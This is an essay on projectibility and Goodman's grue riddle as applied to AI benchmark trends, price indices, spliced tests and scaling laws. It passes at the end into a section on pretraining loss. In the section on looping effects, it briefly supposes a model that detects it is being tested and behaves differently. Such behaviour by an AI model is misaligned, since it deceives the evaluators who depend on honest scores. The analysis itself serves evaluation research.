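# Projectible and Gerrymandered Trends in AI Capability and Safety

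## Goodman's riddle and the parts of a trend line

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to cases not yet observed. Any set of observations fits many generalisations that disagree about the next case. People treat some of these as fair grounds for prediction and dismiss others. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) asked what separates the two groups. This problem is known as the new riddle of induction.

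Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question. Researchers test successive AI models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and plot the scores against the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. A trend line is a curve fitted to those points and extended to later dates or larger models. How far anyone can trust the extension depends on which property the line tracks.

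A property or pattern is "projectible", in Goodman's term, if its observed instances give good reason to expect it in specified unobserved cases. At the other extreme, a measure is gerrymandered if its own boundaries create the pattern, much as the borders of an electoral district can create a majority. The past behaviour of such a measure gives little reason to expect more of the same. The designers of a benchmark can produce one without bad faith, for example by replacing a test that had become too easy.

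### Grue

Goodman began with two observations, that a piece of copper conducts electricity and that a man in a certain room is a third son. The first supports the claim that all copper conducts electricity, but the second gives no support to the claim that all the men in the room are third sons, even if they happen to be. Both inferences generalize from a single instance, so their form cannot explain the difference. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Nelson Goodman* adds that if some other object were copper, it would conduct electricity, but nobody thinks that walking into the room would make a man a third son.

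In the famous example, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is blue. Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Since *t* is still in the future, each of those emeralds is also grue. Each is therefore an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". If support depends only on instances, the two generalisations have exactly the same support.

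The two generalisations imply different things about an emerald first examined after *t*. The first implies that it will be green. The second implies that it will be grue, which for such a stone means blue. No stone has to change colour, since the unexamined ones would have been blue all along. Similar predicates can be defined with red, yellow or any other colour in place of blue, and each yields a different prediction.

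The date in the definition of "grue" cannot by itself be the defect, because whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which words the language treats as basic. This is Goodman's reply to most people's first objection, that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. He uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to use the date to define "green", as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

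Philosophers dispute how much this symmetry proves. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that Hume and the logician W. S. Jevons had already observed that a pattern can break off, Hume of bread that had always nourished and Jevons of patterns in numbers. (The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 41 × 41.) Goodman's new argument was that no account of induction could ever favour green over grue, because any merit of one has an exact counterpart in the other. Norton answers that the symmetry is perfect only in contrived cases, where the two descriptions may well be two notations for the same facts. In ordinary cases, further facts outside the two definitions distinguish green from grue. On this view, the riddle defeats only the crudest rule of induction, which projects any predicate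 whatever from "some are" to "all are". That is still a serious result for trend lines, because extending a column of scores with no information about the tests or the models applies that crude rule.

### Many curves through the same points

The riddle has a version for graphs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models of four successive years score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on some test. Write *x* for the year and *y* for the score. The straight line *y* = 10*x* passes through all four points, and so does every curve of the form

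*y* = 10*x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4),

because the added product is zero in each observed year. In year 5 the product is 24. The straight line gives a score of 50, while the curve gives 74 if *c* is 1 and 26 if *c* is −1. A suitable *c* will produce any other score.

Which curve is simplest depends on how the quantities are defined, which is a problem for the usual reply that we should prefer the simplest curve. If we define a new quantity *z* as *y* minus that added product, the bent curve becomes the straight line *z* = 10*x*, and the old straight line becomes bent. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, extends this point to whole scientific theories: infinitely many models fit any body of data, and a suitable choice of symbols can make any one of them look like a single short equation. Scorzato proposes counting the complexity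 of a model's assumptions only over quantities that people can measure directly with an ordinary margin of error. Scorzato also notes that no solution is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book.

Statisticians have a partial answer in formulas such as Akaike's criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of adjustable parameters. Its defenders argue that redescribing a curve does not change this number. But the criterion compares only curves that someone has proposed, and it estimates how well they will fit new data of the same sort as the old. Forecasters want to predict data from after the last point on the graph, which may be of a different sort.

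### Four choices behind a trend line

The curve is the last of four choices that go into a trend line. A forecaster first chooses a property to measure, a scale for it, and the cases to include, meaning both the models and the test items. Any of the four choices can, like the date in "grue", produce a pattern that fits past observations but doesn't support predictions about new ones.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows all of these parts. It estimates how fast the price of AI text and code services fell between January 2025 and July 2026, using 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word.

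The answer depends first on which property the trend line tracks. The average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year, while an index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell by about 7% a year. The price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year, and the data did not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. The price of fixed capability fell faster than the index because improvement arrives in new models, which go on sale at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpass. "AI is getting cheaper" could refer to any of these measures. "AI is getting more capable" is no more definite. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, warns that scores built on different theories of capability represent different constructs and are not directly comparable.

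The choice of scale determines which features of a line carry information. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types, three of which matter for trends. An ordinal scale gives only order. In Stevens's example, a mineral of hardness 4 is harder than one of hardness 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the quantity measured. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so four metres is twice as long as two metres.

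On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 lie on a straight line, their squares (100, 400, 900 and 1,600) curve upwards, and their logarithms flatten out. All three series rise, and if the scale is ordinal, the order of the scores is the only information they contain. Claims of steady or accelerating progress need at least an interval scale, and claims of doubling need a ratio scale. Statisticians have criticised this typology, though the problem of relabelling remains whatever the scales are called. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its modern users overlook both the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis.

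The number of tasks a model solves on a benchmark is a ratio scale when treated as a count, because it has a true zero, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reprints Stevens's classification, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals. Going from 80% to 90% may take a far larger improvement in ability than going from 40% to 50%, or a smaller one, depending on which tasks remain. For this reason, Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales researchers adopt. Statistical models that estimate ability from many tests can do better than raw scores, but their zero is still a convention. Zhu's capability scale sets it by giving one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a difficulty of 0. Adding five to every model's capability and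 every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so it makes no sense to call one model "twice as capable" as another on such a scale.

The third choice is which cases to include. Suppose a model solves all 50 easy tasks on a test and none of the 50 hard ones, for a score of 50%. If 30 of the easy tasks are replaced with hard ones, the score drops to 20%, though the model hasn't changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes performance, which changes with the difficulty of the items, from ability, which should not. The choice of models matters as much. A line through the best model at each date can rise while the average over all releases falls, if developers are also releasing many small, cheap models. Zhu had a related problem with the final month of data. Prices up to July 2026 came from archived web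 pages, but those for August came from live sources that included listings the archive had never captured, and 462 of the 3,208 priced models appear only in that month. Zhu ended the main series in July. Extending it into August would have mixed a change in prices with a change in which models were counted.

A trend line also depends on which curve the forecaster fits to the data. Zhu's index fell by an average of 40% a year, but the decline was uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini went on sale. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A forecaster who extends the average rate will expect capability to cost 40% less by July 2027, while one who extends the latest seven months will expect about the same price as now.

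### Joining two tests

Researchers replace benchmarks that are no longer useful, so long trends in AI often span more than one test. The table uses invented numbers to show the danger of joining scores from different tests. It gives the best model's percentage score at each date on two tests, A and B, followed by two joined series.

| Date | Test A | Test B | A until 2025, then B | B until 2025, then A |
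|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| End of 2023 | 30 | 59 | 30 | 59 |
| Mid-2024 | 40 | 61 | 40 | 61 |
| End of 2024 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Mid-2025 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| End of 2025 | 51 | 70 | 70 | 51 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| End of 2026 | 51 | 90 | 90 | 51 |

The first joined series climbs by exactly ten points every half-year, but scores on neither test rise that steadily. Scores on A rose until the end of 2024 and then stayed flat, while scores on B were flat until mid-2025 and then rose. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2025, the best model gained nothing on either test, yet the joined series rose ten points only because it switched to a test with higher scores. Extending the line by a year gives an impossible score of 110%.

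"Score on A until 2025, then on B" has the same form as "grue", and the last column is its "bleen". That column uses the same models and the same tests, and its scores stay around 60 until the end of 2024, then drop to around 50 when the test switches.

Joining series is still legitimate, and price statistics depend on it. If a shop replaces a product costing 10 with a new version costing 12, a statistician who has both prices for the same month does not count the difference as inflation. If the new version later drops to 11.40, the index falls by 5%, because 11.40 is 5% less than 12. The index uses the overlapping month to link the two products and combines only the price changes within each product.

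The same repair works for the tests. At the end of 2024 one model scored 50 on A and 60 on B. Multiplying the later B scores by 50/60 removes the false step and turns 60, 70, 80 and 90 into 50, 58, 67 and 75. Subtracting ten points also removes it, but gives 50, 60, 70 and 80. The ratio is the obvious choice for prices because money has a true zero, but choosing between 75 and 80 for the final test score requires an assumption about the scale.

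Linking also requires that the two tests measure the same thing. In the constructed case they evidently do not, since scores on A rose by 30 points while B stayed flat, and later B rose by 30 while A stayed flat. Chaining the scores would remove the jump, but the resulting series would still not describe a single ability. Splicing is therefore legitimate only if some models have taken both tests, their results show that the tests move together, and the linking rule does not depend on how the finished line looks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to many tests at once by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates each score to the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty.

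Even careful links can leave the slope uncertain. Zhu connected older and newer benchmarks through ten "anchor" tests, selected by a rule fixed in advance. Each test needed at least ten scores on either side of 1 July 2024 and enough spread among the newer models to tell them apart. Six of the ten showed signs of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Dropping those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but a rate of change depends on the distances between models, which were less stable. The estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 under one statistical treatment and 0.51 under another, when the main estimate was only 0.51. Under a third treatment it shrank by 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

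### Entrenchment

Goodman answers the riddle by appealing to how often predicates have been used in past predictions. People have projected "green", and other predicates true of the same things, far more often than "grue", which makes "green" better entrenched. He considers only hypotheses with some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine. When two such hypotheses conflict and fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if all its rivals are overridden, and a new predicate can inherit some entrenchment from an older one it derives from. A trend in "score on test A" would thus normally override one in "score on A until 2025, then on B". If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better entrenched predicate, Goodman calls both "nonprojectible". This could easily happen with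 trends in two rival measures of AI capability that both appeared last year.

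## Natural kinds, causes and tests for a projectible trend

Goodman's rule relies on a history of past predictions. Most measures of AI are too new to have one, and it is unclear what such a history would prove. Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), rejected entrenchment as an answer to the riddle and offered two kinds of counterexample, one against the whole theory and one against specific parts essential to it. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no easier to come by than facts about which classes matter in nature. Counting past uses of "green" helps only if earlier speakers meant green, and not some grue-like property that has matched green so far.

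Even so, the record of "green" includes successful predictions, not just habitual use. Anyone who in 1899 projected a predicate like "grue", but with a switching date of 1900, would have wrongly expected emeralds first examined in 1901 to be blue. Every such predicate whose date has passed would have failed in the same way, while projections of "green" kept succeeding. A sceptic can object that this argument is itself an induction, from rivals whose dates have passed to rivals whose dates have not. Forecasters can still apply the idea in practice, because a new measure can build a track record quickly if a trend fitted to its early results predicts the later ones.

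### Similarity and natural properties

In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain why some predicates become entrenched. He held that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things of a kind resemble one another. Green emeralds look more alike to us than a mixture of green and blue ones. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, calls this entrenchment in cognition, as opposed to Goodman's entrenchment in language. Quine thought evolution gave us some reason to trust our sense of similarity, because that sense had helped our ancestors survive.

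That sense developed among plants and predators, so it may be a poor guide to language models. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, makes a related point using images that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained only on altered images also did well on ordinary photographs, and that removing the features responsible for such errors made classifiers less accurate. These findings count against researchers' first explanation, that the errors came from noise in the training data. They also show that some properties support prediction even though no person can see the similarity.

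Quine could accept this, since he expected mature sciences to replace the inborn sense of similarity with their own theories. Buckner also warns about artefacts, which are patterns produced by the instrument itself. A lens flare can help someone work out where the sun was, but it isn't one of the objects in the scene. Benchmark scores may contain artefacts too. For example, a model's familiarity with the multiple-choice format could help predict its score on other multiple-choice tests but little else.

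David Lewis, another American philosopher, held that the difference between projectible and gerrymandered predicates lies in the world. In his account, most predicates pick out miscellaneous collections, and only a sparse set of "natural properties", which he expected physics to discover, mark real divisions. The main objection is that this is circular, because physics relies on induction, and induction already requires a way to tell projectible predicates from the rest. Hatef replies that the case for scientific kinds rests on philosophical arguments for realism about science, not on scientific method, but concedes that the circularity returns if those arguments depend on induction. Whichever side is right, Lewis's account is of little use for forecasting AI, because capabilities such as skill at legal research are not fundamental physical properties.

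### Clusters and their causes

Richard Boyd's account suits everyday and biological categories better. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism maintains the cluster. Tigers share anatomy, diet and behaviour because of common descent, interbreeding, development and the pressures of their environment, and they need no single shared essence. *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (Valero, 2023) reviews the usual objection, which is that this account excludes some of the best kinds in science. Chemical elements and fundamental particles support excellent predictions, yet no mechanism seems to maintain their properties as natural selection might for a species.

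Muhammad Ali Khalidi loosens the condition, requiring only that the properties stand in causal relations, with a few core properties giving rise to many others. No mechanism has to maintain an electron's charge, but the charge explains much of what electrons do. Khalidi's condition does not require people to know the causes, and they often predict well without knowing them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains this with a distinction taken from Khalidi, between the evidence that justifies a prediction and the relations in the world that make it reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Decades of relieved headaches were good evidence that aspirin would keep working, although the chemistry was unknown.

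Matthew Slater drops the mechanism and asks only that the cluster be stable. Slater's example is three friends, Peg, Ralph and Quinn, who like to spend time together. Anyone who sees one of them at the mall can expect to find the others, whatever the reason for the friendship. Manolo Martínez objects that in some scientific categories the information lies in the combination of properties, and turns the three friends into a love triangle to show this. An observer who sees only that Peg is there now learns nothing about the others, but one who sees Peg with Ralph has good reason to think Quinn is absent. Valero responds by requiring no particular structure and calling a category natural to the degree that it supports prediction. Even "things heavier than my head" supports a few predictions, while "discovered on a Tuesday" supports hardly any.

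Such permissive views fit much of the evidence about AI, since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across models, whatever the reason. They are less useful when conditions change. If the three friends meet only because they share a car, the meetings may end when it breaks down, and someone who has only counted sightings will have no warning. Forecasters who extend an AI trend without knowing what drives it risk being surprised in the same way.

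A category can support some predictions without being natural in any of these senses. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) shows that people can reliably project even highly gerrymandered properties if they sample at random and being sampled does not affect whether an object has the property. These conditions allow "green" to be projected but not "grue", because a green emerald in the sample counts as grue but would not have if it had stayed unexamined until after *t*.

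Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 questions at random from a list of 100,000 with no common theme, and a model answers 60% of the 1,000 correctly. Its score on the full list is very likely to be within about three points of 60%. The result doesn't support a similar prediction about next year's model, because nobody draws future models at random from a population that includes present ones. Thorn and Schurz also find that when the sample is small, natural properties give more reliable predictions, and a trend line through one leading model per year is a very small sample.

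### Invariance under intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward puts the causal requirement in a form that applies directly to trend lines. He calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold when someone intervenes on the quantities it relates. An intervention changes one quantity in such a way that any effect on the other must come through that change. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Hanging a heavier weight on a spring does stretch it further, in proportion to the weight, until the load permanently deforms the metal. The law of the spring is invariant up to that load, which engineers can determine.

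A line that relates scores to release dates holds only as long as the causes behind it keep changing at the usual pace. If developers stopped training new models, the best score would stay the same as the years passed. No one can intervene on the date, so this relation is harder to test than one between scores and training compute, where a developer can train two models that differ only in compute. People outside the developer can seldom run such experiments, which is a common complaint about Woodward's approach. Woodward answers that a causal claim concerns what would happen under an intervention, and that other observations can be evidence for it. Those observations are usually weaker evidence than an experiment.

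*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a similar requirement for benchmarks. To support claims about a whole task, such as image classification, a score should stay fairly stable when researchers substitute another reasonable version of the task.

### Jade, memory and skill

Jade is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once took it for one. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim imagines that millions of samples of jade have all been green, and that the records then turn out to show that every sample was jadeite. "All jade is green" still has millions of positive instances and no known exceptions, but nobody should now regard it as well confirmed, because the records contain no evidence about nephrite.

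Kim supports this with an argument about disjunctions, statements that join alternatives with "or". Suppose that every F examined so far is G. Each of those cases is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H may be. If the cases confirmed this wider claim, they would also confirm its implication that every H is G. Anyone could then confirm claims about H without examining any H. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical version, with imagined records of 50,000 people with arthritis who all improved on ibuprofen. Each of these people has "arthritis or lupus", but their improvement is not evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

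Kim considers the objection that any category can be split in this way. For example, every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "all emeralds are green" is still projectible. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the respects that matter, so they form one kind, whereas jadeite and nephrite differ in those respects and do not. The problem comes from joining dissimilar things, and telling which things are dissimilar takes knowledge of the world, such as the chemistry of minerals.

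A test that models can pass by memory or by skill poses the same problem as jade. In a hypothetical example, the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 score 40, 60 and 80 on a test of 100 published problems. Each model can work out 40 of the problems, but the 2025 model also saw the answers to 20 others during training, and the 2026 model saw the answers to 40 others. On 100 new problems of the same difficulty, all three would score about 40. Scores on the published test did rise, but the additional passes are evidence only about memory, much as the green samples were evidence only about jadeite.

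In practice, the two are harder to separate than the minerals. A model may recall a method and adapt it to a new problem, and remembering facts is an ability that some tests are designed to measure. Not every mixture is harmful. Passing a programming test may take largely the same skill in Python as in Java, just as African and non-African emeralds are the same mineral, and researchers can check this by testing models in both languages.

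Mixed categories also support some predictions. P. D. Magnus, whom Valero quotes, points out that both minerals called jade are hard enough for stone tools and useless as food. Similarly, a high score on our invented test would be decent evidence that a model can read the questions, answer in the required format and do well on the same test again. It would not support the conclusion people usually want to draw, that the model can solve new problems.

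Kim's argument applies more widely, to any property that different physical mechanisms can produce. Kim argues that pain in humans and pain in imagined Martians may have as little in common as the two minerals. If that were right, researchers could learn little from one kind of AI model about models that work differently inside. Block answers that different mechanisms can still produce similar behaviour, because the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that thinks, and because natural selection, learning and deliberate design push separate systems towards the same solutions. Eyes have evolved more than once, and they resemble one another because they solve the same optical problem.

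Block also describes the limits of this convergence. Pens share some properties, such as not dissolving in ink, because people design them for writing. But there are no deep scientific laws of pens, since they only have to do a simple job. The same reasoning suggests that developers who train very different models to pass one test will reliably produce models that pass it. Whether those models resemble one another in other respects depends on how many ways there are to pass. There are many ways to pass a simple test, and probably fewer to pass one that demands weeks of varied work.

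### When the classification changes its object

People, unlike minerals or electrons, may change when researchers classify them. Ian Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, called people "moving targets" for this reason and named the process the looping effect. Tsou (2025) gives the example of people diagnosed with depression who come to act in line with prevailing stereotypes, after which psychiatrists may need to revise the category. Laimann (2020), describing Hacking's case studies in *Capricious Kinds*, notes that the changes can go so far that researchers come to regard the original classification as obsolete.

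Hacking held that only human kinds loop, because people must know about the classification and identify with it. Epoché Magazine (2018) describes this restriction as disputed. A similar loop can start with AI models that are unaware of how they are classified, because their developers are aware of it. Developers see which benchmarks customers compare, add similar problems to the training data and release a new model that does better on them. When scores approach the maximum, the benchmark's designers write a harder version, and developers start training for it.

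The analogy is incomplete because a diagnosis can change the person who has it, whereas scoring a finished model affects only its successors. This process is closer to Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Hacking's mechanism would apply more directly to a model that detected that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result.

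Either process breaks Thorn and Schurz's condition that being in the sample should make no difference. How much this matters depends on what the later models have learned. Training for an arithmetic test may teach arithmetic, and then the test still measures what it did before. To find out, researchers can write two sets of problems by the same rules, publish one and keep the other private. Equal gains on both would suggest that training has improved the skill. If only scores on the published problems improve, those scores no longer measure what they did when the test was new.

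### Projecting one inference at a time

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity. They proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the relations a theory predicts between the construct, other traits and observable behaviour. For example, a test of anxiety should agree with other tests of anxiety and give people higher scores when they are awaiting surgery than when they are on holiday. If those predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong.

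Freiesleben and Zezulka bring construct validity to machine learning with a short formula:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of assumptions, *I* is the conclusion, and ∧ means "and". The scores support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. The simplest conclusion, about average performance on further items from the same source, requires assuming that the test items are independent of the models, that they are independent draws from a single distribution, and that there are enough of them. Broader conclusions require more assumptions. For example, to treat better scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, as progress in image classification generally, researchers must also assume that ImageNet represents the task well and that other tests of the task would give consistent results.

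Poor results also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model did badly at predicting events in young people's lives, which led some researchers to ask whether such events are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a small sample or unmeasured predictors. A flat trend in AI scores could also have an ordinary cause, such as errors in a test's answer key.

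*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats projectibility as a property of a specific inference, from particular results to particular unobserved cases under stated conditions, and never of a benchmark as such. A good score on legal questions with the relevant texts supplied may be strong evidence about more questions of that type and weak evidence about open-ended legal work. The observed successes fit "general legal reasoning", but they also fit "answering questions about supplied texts" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions agree on every item in the test but imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. More questions of the old type would not help to choose between them.

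Reynolds lists four common sources of support for a projection. Researchers can test some of the target cases directly, or vary features that might change the result. They can draw on background knowledge about which differences matter. They can also repeat the study at a new level, with another family of models, at another site or in a later period. Reynolds would report each inference as supported, defeated or unresolved, along with its limits, and opposes combining the findings into one projectibility score.

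Practical conclusions usually require several inferences in a row, and Reynolds argues that support for each does not guarantee support for the whole chain:

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence is sufficient for the stated use, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the combined inference that makes *C*₁ first and then *C*₂. Correlations provide a simple illustration, with invented figures. Suppose that benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the quality of draft memos, and that the quality of drafts has a correlation of 0.6 with the results for clients. The correlation between benchmark scores and results for clients must lie within

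0.6 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.36 ± 0.64,

which means anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Two respectable links are compatible with a chain that runs slightly backwards.

In a chain of inferences, the end of one often does not match the start of the next. Reynolds recommends checking for a match in five respects: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A study of a bare language model and a study of a product that adds document search and human review have different objects, even if both reports refer to "the model". Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' method of retrieving documents kept them free of hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a study published in 2025 and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

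One objection is that this adds nothing to existing theories of validity. Michael Kane had already described validation as an assessment of the whole argument from scores to their use, including its assumptions. Reynolds agrees that Kane's framework can accommodate the principle, and offers the audit as a way to find missing links when the studies come from different organisations. Timo Freiesleben argued in 2026 that this style of validation cannot establish what a capability such as reasoning means, and that benchmarks need nomological networks to do so. Reynolds replies that even a well-supported claim about reasoning would not show whether a product works in a law office. Both points seem right, since they concern different questions. But the audit contains no general rule for how similar two situations must be. Judging that requires knowing what affects the outcome, so forecasters still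 need the causal knowledge that Boyd and Khalidi emphasise.

### Do categories depend on our interests?

Reynolds judges each projection relative to a target and a use, which people choose. One could object that every classification reflects human interests, so no trend is more genuine than any other. Hatef answers by distinguishing two ways a category can depend on people. Scientists' aims led them to form the concept of a quark, but quarks would behave the same way if nobody had thought of them. Money depends on people more deeply, because nothing would be money if no one treated it as money.

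Most AI benchmarks resemble the concept of a quark in this respect. Someone may write a test of Norwegian tax law because the subject interests them, but their interest doesn't make the next model's answers right or wrong. If that interest leads developers to train harder for the test, it is one of the causes of the trend, and forecasters can study it like any other cause.

Other categories are more like money. One example is "tasks that employers pay people to do". If models take over the easier half of those tasks and employers stop paying people for them, the tasks leave the category. The models' success rate on the remaining tasks could then fall even as the models improve. A forecast for such a category has to predict changes in its membership as well as changes in the models. The same applies to ratings of "acceptable" or "harmful" answers when the raters' standards shift. Interests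 affect projectibility in these cases, but researchers can investigate how, for example by scoring new models on an old, fixed list of tasks.

### Five questions for a trend

The theories disagree about what makes a category natural, but they suggest many of the same checks. Five questions cover most of them. One serious fault, such as a change of test halfway through the trend, can outweigh four good answers, so the answers do not add up to a score out of five.

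1. *Do rival descriptions fit the same data?* A forecaster should write down at least one serious rival and find a case on which the two disagree. For Zhu's price index, the rivals were a steady fall and a few large drops followed by a flat stretch. If no available evidence favours either description, an honest forecast includes both.

2. *Does the shape survive a change of scale?* Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% show shrinking gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the same scores rise in nearly equal steps of about 1. Whether progress is "slowing" or "steady" then depends on the scale, and the forecaster needs an independent reason to prefer one. A halt in the scores, by contrast, would appear on both.

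3. *Does it survive a change of items or models?* Researchers can replace the published items with new ones of the same type, remove a group of items, or fit the line to a different family of models. A trend that persists under such changes probably reflects something more general than the original selection. A trend that disappears may still be real, but it holds only for the narrower set of cases, as with the model that could solve just the problems it had seen.

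4. *Is there a known cause, and what would remove it?* If scores rise because developers spend more on training each year, the trend depends on their budgets. If scores rise because developers train on similar problems, a new type of problem could end the trend overnight. Without a known cause, a forecaster can still extend a stable line a short way, but has no means of saying where it will stop.

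5. *Has the trend predicted data that played no part in fitting it?* The forecaster should choose the curve before seeing the later results, and compare its errors with those of simple alternatives such as "no change" or "the same gain as last year". Otherwise, any of the many curves that pass through the old points can look successful. The distance of the prediction matters too. A line that has repeatedly predicted results six months ahead has earned some trust for the next six months, and much less for the next five years.

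## Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers make it a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text before post-training begins. It is the strongest candidate for a lawlike trend in AI because researchers have accurately predicted the loss of large models from experiments on small ones.

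"Loss is predictable" can mean that loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power, that it falls predictably from year to year, or that it predicts what models will be able to do. The first claim has much better evidence than the other two.

### Loss, perplexity and compression

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation of loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text that was not in the training data, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

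*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. *L* is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their mean, 1.46. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, which here is 4.3. The model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

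Loss also measures compression. Claude Shannon's work on information theory implies that a program can use the model's predictions to store the text in about *L*/ln 2 bits per token, or 2.1 bits in this example. Loss therefore has a natural unit and a true zero, which most measures of AI capability lack. A model with a loss of 1 needs half as many bits as one with a loss of 2, though it may not be twice as able in any other sense.

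### The scaling formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell with size according to a power law. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, multiplied the loss by about 0.84, as long as the model had enough data. Similar laws held for training data and for compute, the number of calculations in training. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

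Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula that combines model size and data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Their largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

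1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94,

a perplexity of about 7.

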